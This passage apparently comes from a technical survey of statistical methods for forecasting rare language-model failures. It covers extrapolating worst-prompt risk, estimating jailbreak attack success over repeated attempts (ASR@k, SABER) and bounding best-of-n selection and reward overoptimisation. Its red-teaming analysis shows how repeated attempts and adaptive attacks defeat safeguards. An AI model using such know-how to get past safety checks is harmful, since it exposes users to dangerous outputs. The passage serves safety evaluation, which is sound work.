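*Behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose θ exceeds a chosen level. The fitted line gives it directly. In the example, about one prompt in 200,000 has a θ above 0.1, and about one in 61 million has a θ above 0.5.

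*Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. The forecast uses values of θ drawn at random, from the test data for common prompts and from the fitted line for rarer ones. If the 989 prompts outside the table have a θ of practically zero, the example gives about 0.74 expected failures in 100,000 prompts and an aggregate risk of about 50%. Averaging θ over the test would give 0.16 expected failures and a risk of 15%. Most of the forecast risk therefore comes from prompts more dangerous than any in the test.

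Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) is not a safe upper limit for the worst prompt. By definition, each prompt exceeds Q(n) with probability 1/n, so the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds it is about 63%. By the union bound, the worst prompt exceeds Q(n/δ) with probability at most δ. With δ = 1% and 100,000 prompts, the line has to extend to one prompt in ten million, and the forecast rises from 7% to 36%.

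### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which are the versions before training as assistants. These models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the error rates may not carry over to current models.

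| Worst-query risk | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in log₁₀ θ | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal method fits a normal distribution to all the values of z, so the many ordinary prompts determine the tail of the fit. An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of 250. The straight-line method's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

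The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Users can therefore expect a fairly good forecast most of the time and occasionally a useless one. The forecasts also tend to be high, since a perfect Q(n) would be too low 63% of the time.

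For behaviour frequency, the average error in log₁₀ fell from 0.84 to 0.76 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, while the log-normal method's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test prompts and up to 500,000 deployment prompts, the error was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

In most of these experiments, θ was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a single pass through the model can compute it. The probability of getting any harmful answer can be much higher. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and counted those with a relevant keyword. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17, but a hundred samples can't give a nonzero estimate of θ below 0.01, so the values could vary much less. A prompt with no failures in its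 sample has an estimated θ of zero and a z of minus infinity, which can't be used to fit a line, so the method needs at least ten prompts with observed failures.

### Why a forecast can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into several parts, one of which is noise from the fit. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the slope of a line through ten such points has a standard error of roughly 45%. In the invented example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 7%. Changing the slope by that standard error in either direction, while keeping the line through the middle of the ten points, moves the forecast to 2% or 39%. Jones and colleagues report no such range and list uncertainty estimates as future work. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* describes a Bayesian alternative, which averages the forecast over all plausible parameters. This would account for uncertainty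 about the slope, but not for the possibility that the tail isn't straight.

The forecast tends to be too low if the tail of z is heavier than exponential, and too high if the tail is lighter. It can also be too low if deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks, because the test's ten highest values then come only from other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and took θ to be the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Real users' prompts are more varied than prompts that one model writes from one instruction, which may be why these forecasts were too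 low, whereas those of Jones and colleagues were usually too high.

The method also assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. If the ten highest-scoring prompts are all rewordings of one request, they provide little more evidence than a single prompt. If users change, the tail can change far more than the typical prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when the KL divergence between two score distributions is arbitrarily small, the score that one prompt in n exceeds can differ between them by any amount if n is large enough. In one of their experiments, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack more than quadrupled the squared error.

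### Forecasting from the observed values alone

Angell and colleagues also predict the worst prompt, but they don't fit a tail. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with θ at most τ, their estimate for n independent new prompts is

P(largest θ > τ) ≈ 1 − F(τ)^n.

They tested the forecasting method on 7,725 prompts from their paraphrase experiment, 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They used a random 30% of the prompts as the test and the other 70% as the deployment, and the predictions agreed well with the results at various thresholds.

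Forecasting across this split is much easier than forecasting a real deployment. The "deployment" is only 2.3 times as large as the test. The split also ignores which request a prompt came from, so nearly every request appears in both parts, and the chance that even one of the 309 is missing from the test is about 4%. The experiment shows that θ for some wordings helps to predict the worst θ among other wordings of the same requests. To check whether the forecast works for new requests, a tester would have to keep all 25 wordings of each request on the same side of the split.

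The formula also gives zero probability of exceeding the highest θ in the test, whatever n is, because F(τ) is 1 when τ equals that θ. However, in a random 30/70 split between test and deployment, the prompt with the highest θ falls in the deployment part 70% of the time. The method can estimate how often prompts as bad as those already seen will recur, but forecasting worse ones requires an assumption about the tail.

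### Whether a forecast can replace a bound

Without an assumption about the prompts it missed, a small test can't give a 95% upper limit below 1 on the worst θ, the highest failure probability of any prompt in the larger deployment. A better way of fitting the curve wouldn't change this. By the 3/m rule, a test of 1,000 random prompts with no failures can't rule out that 0.29% of all prompts make the model fail every time, and a deployment of 90,000 prompts would contain about 260 of those.

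Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecast, fine-tuning it so that a line fitted to the results of a small test predicts θ for the worst prompts in a much larger set. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the prompts are attempts to extract a password. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. But the training requires deployment-sized sets of prompts, and they tested the result only on the kinds of prompts used in training. An unfamiliar kind of attack could still produce a much higher θ than the line predicts.

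A forecast is more useful as a reason for caution. If it predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will fail 7% of the time, the developer has grounds to delay a release or test further, even if no tested prompt came close to that rate. Forecasts can also help decide where to test. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner, and 79% of the time when the results differed by more than a factor of 100.

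A developer who publishes a forecast should state the assumed shape of the tail, the source of the prompts, and how far the line extends beyond the data. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues extended it by a factor of at most 900. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a day of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 would extend it by a factor of 2.5 million. Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. They also suggest updating the forecast from live traffic, so that the developer can see whether new prompts still fall near the line and have a chance to stop the deployment if they don't.

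## Repeated attempts in red-teaming

A red team often works from a fixed list of harmful requests and tries each one many times. The usual measure is the attack success rate at k attempts (ASR@k), which is the share of test prompts on which at least one of k attempts produces a failure. If the attempts are independent, a prompt with failure probability θ produces no failure in k attempts with probability (1−θ)^k, so ASR@k is one minus the average of (1−θ)^k over the list. This formula does not cover attackers who adapt, because their attempts are not independent.

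### Estimating ASR@k from a log

Suppose a tester makes m attempts on one prompt and c of them are failures. For any k up to m, the standard estimate of the probability of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, credit this estimator to Chen and colleagues, who derived it for tests of how well models write code. In that field the same quantity goes by the name pass@k, because there a success is welcome.

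C(m, k) is the number of sets of k attempts in the log, and C(m−c, k) is the number of those sets without a failure, so the estimate is the share of sets that contain at least one failure. Any set chosen without looking at the results contains a failure with probability 1−(1−θ)^k. The estimate is unbiased because its expected value equals that probability.

For example, let m = 100, c = 2 and k = 50. A random set of 50 attempts misses the first failure with probability 50/100 and then misses the second with probability 49/99. The product is 0.247, so the estimated chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is 75.3%. Multiplying one fraction per failure also avoids computing C(100, 50), which has 30 digits.

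A common shortcut puts the observed rate c/m into the formula for independent outputs, which here gives 1−0.98^50, or 63.6%. By Jensen's inequality, this estimate is too low on average because (1−x)^k is convex in x. The shortcut also equals the chance of finding a failure in k results drawn from the log with replacement. Those draws can repeat a result and so cover fewer than k separate attempts, which lowers the chance of finding a failure.

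The smallest case shows the bias exactly. Let θ = 1/2 and m = k = 2, so that the true probability of at least one failure is 75%. The log contains zero, one or two failures with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The unbiased estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%.

The bias can be very large when k is larger than m. If θ = 0.001, the probability of at least one failure in k = 1,000 attempts is 63%. A test of m = 100 attempts finds no failures 90% of the time, and the shortcut then gives an estimate of zero. Averaged over repeated tests, its estimate is 9.5%. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the bias, because the shortcut is biased in the same direction on all of them.

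When k exceeds m, no function of c is an unbiased estimator of 1−(1−θ)^k, because the expected value of any function of c is a polynomial in θ of degree at most m, but 1−(1−θ)^k has degree k. Estimating this probability for more attempts than were made therefore requires an assumption about how θ varies between prompts.

Even for k up to m, the estimate for a single prompt can be very noisy. At k = m it is 1 if the log contains any failure and 0 otherwise. The tester also has to fix m in advance, because stopping at the first failure inflates the estimate. In that case c is always 1, so for k = 1 the formula gives 1/m, which averages 4.7% for a prompt with θ = 0.01. A tester who stops at the first failure should instead report the share of prompts whose first failure came within k attempts.

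### Ten thousand draws per request

Angell and colleagues ran their experiment on five models, sampling 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0. For comparison, they also took one answer to each of the 313 requests by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Requests that failed under greedy decoding | Requests that failed at least once in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
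| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judged by a single greedy answer, the last four models look almost equally safe, each failing on one to five requests. After 10,000 draws, Llama-3.1-8B has failed on about four times as many requests as Olmo-3-7B.

The ranking can also change with the number of draws. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 draws per request. (The paper's text has "Llama-3.2-8B" here, which is not one of the five models.) A comparison of two models at one value of k may therefore be wrong for an attacker who makes more attempts.

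The two columns differ in sampling settings as well as in the number of attempts. The first column uses greedy decoding, which gives essentially the same answer every time, so repeating it would barely raise the figures. Because the first column is not ASR@1 at temperature 1.0, the table doesn't show how much of the increase comes from switching to random sampling.

The judge's false alarms also add up over so many draws. If the judge wrongly flagged two in 100,000 outputs on every request, that would produce a figure of 18%, like Olmo's, even with no real failures. A tester can check for this by reading the flagged outputs, starting with the requests that have only one or two of them.

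The requests without a failure may also be unsafe. By the 3/m rule, θ for any one of them could still be 0.0003, in which case a further 10,000 draws would produce a failure with probability 95%.

### Why the average falls as a power of k

For a single prompt, the chance that a model withstands k attempts falls exponentially with k. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (θ = 0.01), the model has a 37% chance of withstanding 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of withstanding 1,000. But studies of repeated sampling have found that the average of this chance over many prompts falls much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

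After k attempts, the surviving prompts are mostly those with θ below about 1/k. A prompt with θ = 10/k has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving. Average survival therefore depends on how many prompts have θ very close to zero. If the share of prompts with θ below x is proportional to x^b for small x, average survival is proportional to k^(−b).

To make this precise, suppose that near zero the probability density of θ is Aθ^(b−1), for constants A and b above zero. For large k, the prompts that matter have a small θ, so we can replace (1−θ)^k with e^(−kθ). The average survival is then approximately

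∫ Aθ^(b−1)·e^(−kθ) dθ = A·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove a converse. Under mild regularity conditions, a power law in k implies that the density has this form near zero.

For example, if θ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average survival is 1/(k+1), even though each prompt's survival falls exponentially. If instead every prompt has a θ of at least 0.01, the average survival is at most 0.99^k, so it does not follow a power law.

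Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation against logs from two earlier studies. In one, a family of small models called Pythia attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, attackers repeatedly tried 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, on several commercial models and Llama 3 8B. In most cases the single-attempt success rates were concentrated near zero in the way the theorem requires. The exception was Llama 3 8B, for which every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so none had an extremely small θ and ASR@k rose faster than a power law.

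On a fixed list of prompts, the power law eventually ends. Let k be the number of attempts and θ a prompt's chance of failing on each attempt. Once k is far above 1/θ for the hardest prompt that can fail, the average chance that prompts that can fail survive all k attempts also falls exponentially.

### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution gives an exact formula with this behaviour. Its density is θ^(α−1)·(1−θ)^(β−1)/B(α, β), where α and β are positive and B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β) makes the total probability 1. Near zero the density is proportional to θ^(α−1), so the average survival falls as k^(−α).

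To find the constant, we multiply the density by (1−θ)^N and integrate. The extra factor only changes β to β+N, so

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β+N)/B(α, β) = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N)/(Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N)).

For large N, Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N) is close to N^(−α), which gives

1 − ASR@N ≈ Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)·N^(−α).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average θ, which is ASR@1, is α/(α+β) = 9.1%. The average survival after 1,000 attempts is about Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) × 1,000^(−0.4) ≈ 1.69 × 0.0631, or 10.7%, so ASR@1,000 is about 89%.

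Survival falls slowly because the remaining prompts are increasingly hard to break. If a random prompt has survived j attempts, its chance of producing a harmful output on the next is α/(α+β+j). In this example, that chance falls from 9.1% on the first attempt to 0.04% after a thousand harmless outputs. As Bay and Yearick note, halving survival requires 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 5.7 times as many here. Raising ASR from 89% to 95% takes about 6,600 attempts per prompt in total.

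### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta formula to predict ASR@N from a smaller number of attempts, n. In its experiments, each attempt redraws both the wording of the attack and the model's answer, so θ describes a request combined with a particular attack program, whereas for Angell and colleagues it describes one fixed wording. The method, called SABER, has three steps.

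1. Make n attempts on each request and record the number of failures, c.
2. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. Under the Beta assumption, c failures in n attempts have probability C(n, c)·B(c+α, n−c+β)/B(α, β).
3. Start from the measured ASR@n and extend it with the fitted exponent: 1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

When a request has no failures in n attempts, the second step allows for a small but nonzero θ, while the c/n shortcut assumes the request can never fail. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 26% of requests have no failures in 100 attempts, so the shortcut predicts an ASR@1,000 of about 74%. Step 3 predicts 89.5%, close to the exact 89.4%.

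Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attack programs, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the twelve combinations, and used random samples of 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut.

The paper's introduction gives SABER's error in this setting as 1.25, but the errors for the twelve combinations average 1.66. Another passage gives 1.8 for SABER and 9.4 for the shortcut, also for predictions from 100 to 1,000 attempts. Readers can reproduce only the figures of 1.66 and 12.04 from the published results.

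The largest error was 6 points, where the method predicted 82.5% and the measured value was 88.6%. The predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates more often than it overestimates. Anyone who uses it for a safety claim should therefore add a margin.

The exponent also explains why one attack can overtake another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own judge, the fitted distributions imply an ASR@1 of about 27% for one program and 15% for another. The second had overtaken the first by 15 attempts per request, and at 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75%. The fitted values of α were 0.16 for the first program and 0.37 for the second. A larger α means that the surviving requests disappear faster. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, but its formulas agree with the results.)

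A simpler approach is to plot ASR@k for small k and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues criticise this method because an ordinary line fit treats the estimates at different k as independent and equally reliable. The estimates all come from the same counts, so their errors are correlated, and some errors are much larger than others. The fitted line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution to the counts, and their predictions were closer to the results of 10,000 attempts per problem.

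Measurements at small k can also miss the slow part of the curve. Suppose the average survival is 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The first term dominates up to k = 10, and extrapolating it alone to k = 1,000 gives a survival of 0.1%. The true value is 0.6%, because the second term falls much more slowly.

A tester with a limited number of attempts has to decide how to divide them among requests. Feng and colleagues simulated 10,000 attempts with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and found that the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests. With only 159 requests, the standard error of α would be at least 0.036, however many attempts each request received. Changing α by two such standard errors still keeps the forecast from 100 to 1,000 attempts between about 88% and 91%, but the uncertainty in the remaining survival grows with every further tenfold extension.

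Kazdan and colleagues concentrate the attempts on the prompts with the fewest failures so far. They show that, for estimating success within k attempts, the most attempts should go to prompts with θ near 1/(2k), which is one in 2,000 for k = 1,000. The likelihood in step 2 remains valid under this rule because each choice depends only on earlier results. The unbiased estimator is not valid under it, because the number of attempts on a prompt then depends on its failures.

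All these forecasts depend on prompts with a θ well below 1/n, and the test provides very little information about those prompts. Feng and colleagues checked how well the Beta distribution fitted their data, and the fit passed in nine of the twelve combinations, but this check mainly concerns values of θ large enough to produce failures in the log. SABER's confidence interval also accounts only for the uncertainty in α, not for the error in the measured ASR@n or the possibility that θ doesn't follow a Beta distribution.

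### Prompts that never fail

If a share π of the prompts have θ exactly 0, ASR@k levels off at 1−π as the attacker makes more attempts. This can happen if a filter blocks every harmful answer to those prompts, or if the software discards the unlikely tokens that a harmful answer would need. Without such a barrier, θ can be extremely small but not zero, because ordinary sampling that keeps every token gives every possible answer a positive probability.

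Feng and colleagues extend their formula to this case by applying the Beta distribution only to the other prompts:

ASR@N ≈ (1−π)·(1 − Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)·N^(−α)).

With π = 10%, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the formula gives 80% at 1,000 attempts and 89.4% at a million. If no prompt has θ = 0, the same α and β give 99.3% at a million.

A developer cannot prove from a log of attempts that the attack success rate will stay below 100% however many attempts are made. A prompt that has failed 1,000 times may have a per-attempt success probability θ of 0 or 10^-5, and if θ is 10^-5, an attacker who makes a million attempts will almost certainly succeed. A developer who claims that some requests can never succeed therefore needs evidence about the safeguard itself, such as a proof that the filter blocks every answer to those requests.

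### The "effective number of attempts"

Another way to adjust for differences between prompts is to replace k with an effective number of attempts,

k_eff = k/(1+(k−1)ρ),

where ρ is again the correlation between two attempts on the same randomly chosen prompt. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, use this expression to motivate a training method that makes a model's answers more varied. They call the adjustment heuristic and crude.

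The same expression for k_eff correctly gave the value of repeated draws for estimating p. To test whether it also predicts ASR@k, we can put it into the formula for independent outputs, which gives 1−(1−p)^k_eff, and compare the result with the exact answer for a Beta distribution. For this distribution ρ = 1/(α+β+1), so α = 0.4 and β = 4 give ρ = 0.185.

| Attempts, k | Exact ASR@k | k_eff | Prediction from k_eff | Prediction from k, as if all prompts had θ = p |
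|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 3.8 | 30.1% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 5.2 | 38.9% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 5.4 | 40.1% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 5.4 | 40.2% | 100% |

At 1,000 attempts, the risk predicted from the effective number, k_eff, is about 40%, but the true risk is 89%. More attempts hardly change the prediction because k_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.4. The true risk keeps rising towards 100% because every prompt in this example has a positive θ.

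The formula fails because the chance of at least one failure depends on the whole distribution of θ, while ρ describes only pairs of attempts. Bay and Yearick make this distinction and limit the formula to estimating the average success rate. The two sets of prompts compared earlier both have p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1. For a thousand attempts, the effective number gives a risk of about 1% for both sets, but the true risks are 1% and 59%.

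When p is much smaller than ρ, the prediction is close to the lower bound from the first two moments of the number of failures, and so to the lowest risk consistent with p and ρ. In the Beta example, that bound is 35% at 1,000 attempts. An attacker's chance of success can be far higher, so k_eff can't support a claim that repeated attempts are safe.

### Reporting the results

A report of ASR@k should include the sampling settings, the judge, whether the prompt's wording stays fixed between attempts, and whether every attempt starts a new session. If attackers could learn from earlier answers, the report should describe that as a separate test, because neither the unbiased estimator nor the Beta forecast applies to it.

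Reporting ASR@k for one value of k is rarely enough, since the ranking of models or attacks can depend on k. It is most useful to publish the number of attempts and failures for every prompt, along with the rule for stopping. Anyone can then calculate ASR@k for every k up to m, fit another distribution or see which prompts cause most of the failures. If the prompts are too dangerous to release, the tester can publish the counts without the text.

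If the listed prompts are a reasonable sample of the ones the claim is about, a tester can calculate an interval for ASR@k by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, with all their attempts, and recalculating ASR@k each time. ASR@k gives every prompt equal weight, so it measures the share of the listed requests an attacker can get answered, not the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

An invented report with the α and β used above might read: "We made 1,000 independent attempts on each of 159 requests, at temperature 1.0. The attack success rate was 9% at one attempt, 41% at 10, 74% at 100 and 89% at 1,000 (95% interval: 83% to 94%). Seventeen requests produced no failures. People confirmed at least one flagged output for each of the others." If the tester adds a forecast of 96% at 10,000 attempts, the report should label it as an extrapolation, name the assumed distribution and give a second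 forecast from a model in which the seventeen remaining requests never fail. The second forecast would stay at 89%, and the gap between the two would show how much the first depends on requests that produced no failures in the test.

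## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs for one prompt and shows the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. A judge's score determines whether that output is a failure. Depending on how the two scores are related, selection can make failures rarer or more common, but it can't multiply their probability by more than n.

### A bound for any selector

The chosen output is one of the n that the model generated. If it fails, then at least one of the n fails, so

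P(chosen output fails) ≤ P(any failure) ≤ np.

The first step holds however the output is chosen, even if someone deliberately picks the most harmful one. The second step is the union bound, which holds even if the outputs depend on each other.

If the outputs are independent, the risk varies widely with the selector. The last column uses p = 0.001 and n = 16.

| How the selector treats failures | P(chosen output fails) | Example |
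|---|---|---|
| Picks a failure whenever there is one | 1−(1−p)^n | 1.59% |
| Chooses without regard to failure | p | 0.1% |
| Picks a harmless output whenever there is one | p^n | 10^-48 |

The last row is unrealistic even for a perfect selector, because all n outputs answer the same prompt. For a random prompt, the chance that all of them fail is E[θ^n], which is at least p^n and can be as high as p. If one prompt in a thousand always fails and the others never do, the selector has no harmless output to pick for that prompt, so the user sees a failure one time in a thousand, whatever n is.

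A flawed reward model can produce a failure probability close to the one in the first row even if it isn't designed to select failures. Suppose all failures score in the top 1% of outputs, and that they are spread evenly through that range and make up a tenth of the outputs in it, so p is again 0.001. With n = 16, the chosen output is in the top 1% with probability 14.9%, so it fails with probability 1.49%.

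An operator who uses best-of-16 to give a million answers generates 16 million outputs. To keep the risk of any failure among the answers to 1% with an unknown selector, the operator needs a per-output failure probability p of at most 6.25 × 10^-10. By the 3/m rule, showing this takes 4.8 billion outputs with no failures. The operator could instead run the whole system 300 million times and judge only the chosen outputs, which takes the same number of outputs but a sixteenth of the judgments. However, that result holds only for the tested reward model and value of n, while a limit on p covers every selector.

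The np bound applies only if the system chooses among n complete outputs. A system that merges several outputs into a new one could create a failure that none of them contained. A system that draws 16 versions of each paragraph and keeps the best can multiply the probability of a given text by up to 16 at every paragraph. Over ten paragraphs, the failure probability could rise by a factor of up to 16^10, about a trillion.

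### The distribution of the chosen output

Let U be the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than a given output. If there are no ties, U is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single output. The chosen output has the largest of n such values, so

P(U ≤ u) = u^n,

and U has density n·u^(n−1). The average of U is n/(n+1), which is also the chance that the chosen output scores higher than a fresh one. For n = 16 this is 94%, and half of the chosen outputs come from the top 4.2% of scores.

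In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the probability that best-of-n returns a particular output y. If a share F of outputs score no higher than y, and a share F⁻ score strictly lower, that probability is F^n − (F⁻)^n. Because the slope of u^n is at most n for u between 0 and 1, this is at most n times the probability of y in a single sample.

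We can also calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities.

1. At quantile U, the ratio is n·U^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log U.
2. For the chosen output, P(−log U ≥ x) = e^(−nx), so −log U has mean 1/n.
3. The average logarithm is therefore log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 1.84 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

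Many earlier papers used this formula as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that when a model has a finite number of possible outputs, the formula is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n sampling can at most make the better output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate if every output is improbable. If no output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 for n = 16 and δ = 10^-6.

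The KL divergence gives only a weak limit on rare failures, as in the comparison of tests with deployment. If p is one in a million, a KL divergence of 1.84 allows a failure probability of up to 16.5%, whereas the union bound limits it to 0.0016%.

### How much the measured reward can rise

The KL divergence is more useful for bounding the average reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, selection can raise the average by at most σ√(2·KL). The later version by Mroueh and Nitsure has the same sub-Gaussian condition.

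The proof resembles the one for the expected maximum. Let S be the reward minus its mean under the base model. For any positive s, Jensen's inequality gives

s·E_new[S] ≤ KL + log E_base[exp(sS)] ≤ KL + σ²s²/2.

Dividing by s and setting s = √(2·KL)/σ gives the result. The first inequality follows from writing the base average as an average over the new distribution, weighting each output by the ratio of its old probability to its new one.

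The table compares this bound with the earlier one, which used log n instead of the KL divergence. The last column gives the true gain for normal rewards.

| n | KL limit | σ√(2·KL) | σ√(2 log n) | Normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.67σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 2.35σ | 1.77σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52σ | 2.88σ | 2.34σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |

For n = 16, the KL bound is within 9% of the true gain. Mroueh also gives a version for rewards with somewhat heavier tails, which adds a term proportional to the KL divergence. With exponential rewards of mean 1 and n = 16, that bound is 3.75 and the true gain is 2.38.

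Neither version shows that selection will help. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two models with the same average reward can benefit very differently from extra samples. If one model always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, best-of-16 sampling leaves the first model's average at 0.5 and raises the second's to 0.99998.

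### Why information bounds fail for heavy tails

The proof above requires E[exp(sS)] to be finite for some positive s, which fails for tails such as exp(−√t). No bound based on the KL divergence alone holds for such tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed reward, the average reward can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small.

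For example, suppose P(S > t) = exp(−√t), and we raise the probability that the reward S exceeds 100 million to one in a million. This adds at least 100 to the average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.01, because the log probability ratio is about 10,000 but applies to one output in a million.

Zhang and colleagues construct a selector with the same problem. They measure how much the choice depends on the scores by the mutual information I, which is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if the choice did not depend on the scores. For independent σ-sub-Gaussian scores with mean zero, the chosen score averages at most σ√(2I).

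Suppose the selector takes the highest of n scores with probability c/log n, for a constant c, and otherwise chooses at random. Its mutual information stays bounded as n grows. If the tail is exp(−t^a) with a below 1, the expected maximum grows like (log n)^(1/a), so the expected chosen score grows without limit, at least as fast as (log n)^(1/a − 1). The table uses a = 1/2 and c = 1.

| n | Chance of taking the maximum | Mutual information | Expected chosen score |
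|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 14.5% | 0.59 | 10 |
| 10^6 | 7.2% | 0.74 | 17 |
| 10^12 | 3.6% | 0.84 | 31 |

With standard normal scores, the same selector would gain only about 0.35 at n = 10^6, and less as n grew further, so the failure comes from the heavy tail. The selector differs from best-of-n, whose mutual information is log n, but it shows that limited mutual information doesn't limit the expected score when tails are heavy.

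Rényi divergences of order α above 1 give large ratios more weight. For the selector in the table with a million scores, the Rényi information of order 2 is 8.6, compared with a mutual information of 0.74. For best-of-n, integrating the ratio n·u^(n−1) raised to the power α gives

D_α ≤ (1/(α−1))·log(n^α/(α(n−1)+1)),

which is 2.11 for n = 16 and α = 2, and never exceeds log n. If the reward has sub-Weibull norm at most K, Zhang and colleagues prove that best-of-n raises its average by at most

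K·(2^(1/a)·(D_α + B)^(1/a) + 2),

where B depends only on α and a. The bound grows like (log n)^(1/a), which is the right rate for the worst tails in the class.

However, the constants are large. For the tail exp(−√t), K is 4, and with n = 16 and α = 2 the bound is at least 195, while the true gain is 11. The earlier inequality for heavy-tailed maxima bounds the expected maximum by 34, so it is the better choice for best-of-n. The Rényi approach is more useful for a model fine-tuned to raise its reward, because there may be no fixed n to put into a bound on the maximum.

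All these bounds limit the *measured* reward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe "catastrophic Goodhart" behaviour, Kwa and colleagues' term for measured reward growing without limit while true quality doesn't improve. But the bound rules out only unlimited growth of the measured reward at a fixed n. It would hold even if the reward model produced pure noise, in which case selection would never improve quality.

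### When selection improves true quality

Suppose the measured reward is S = V + ε, where V is the output's true quality and ε is an independent error. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The tails of V and ε determine which explanation is more likely at very high scores.

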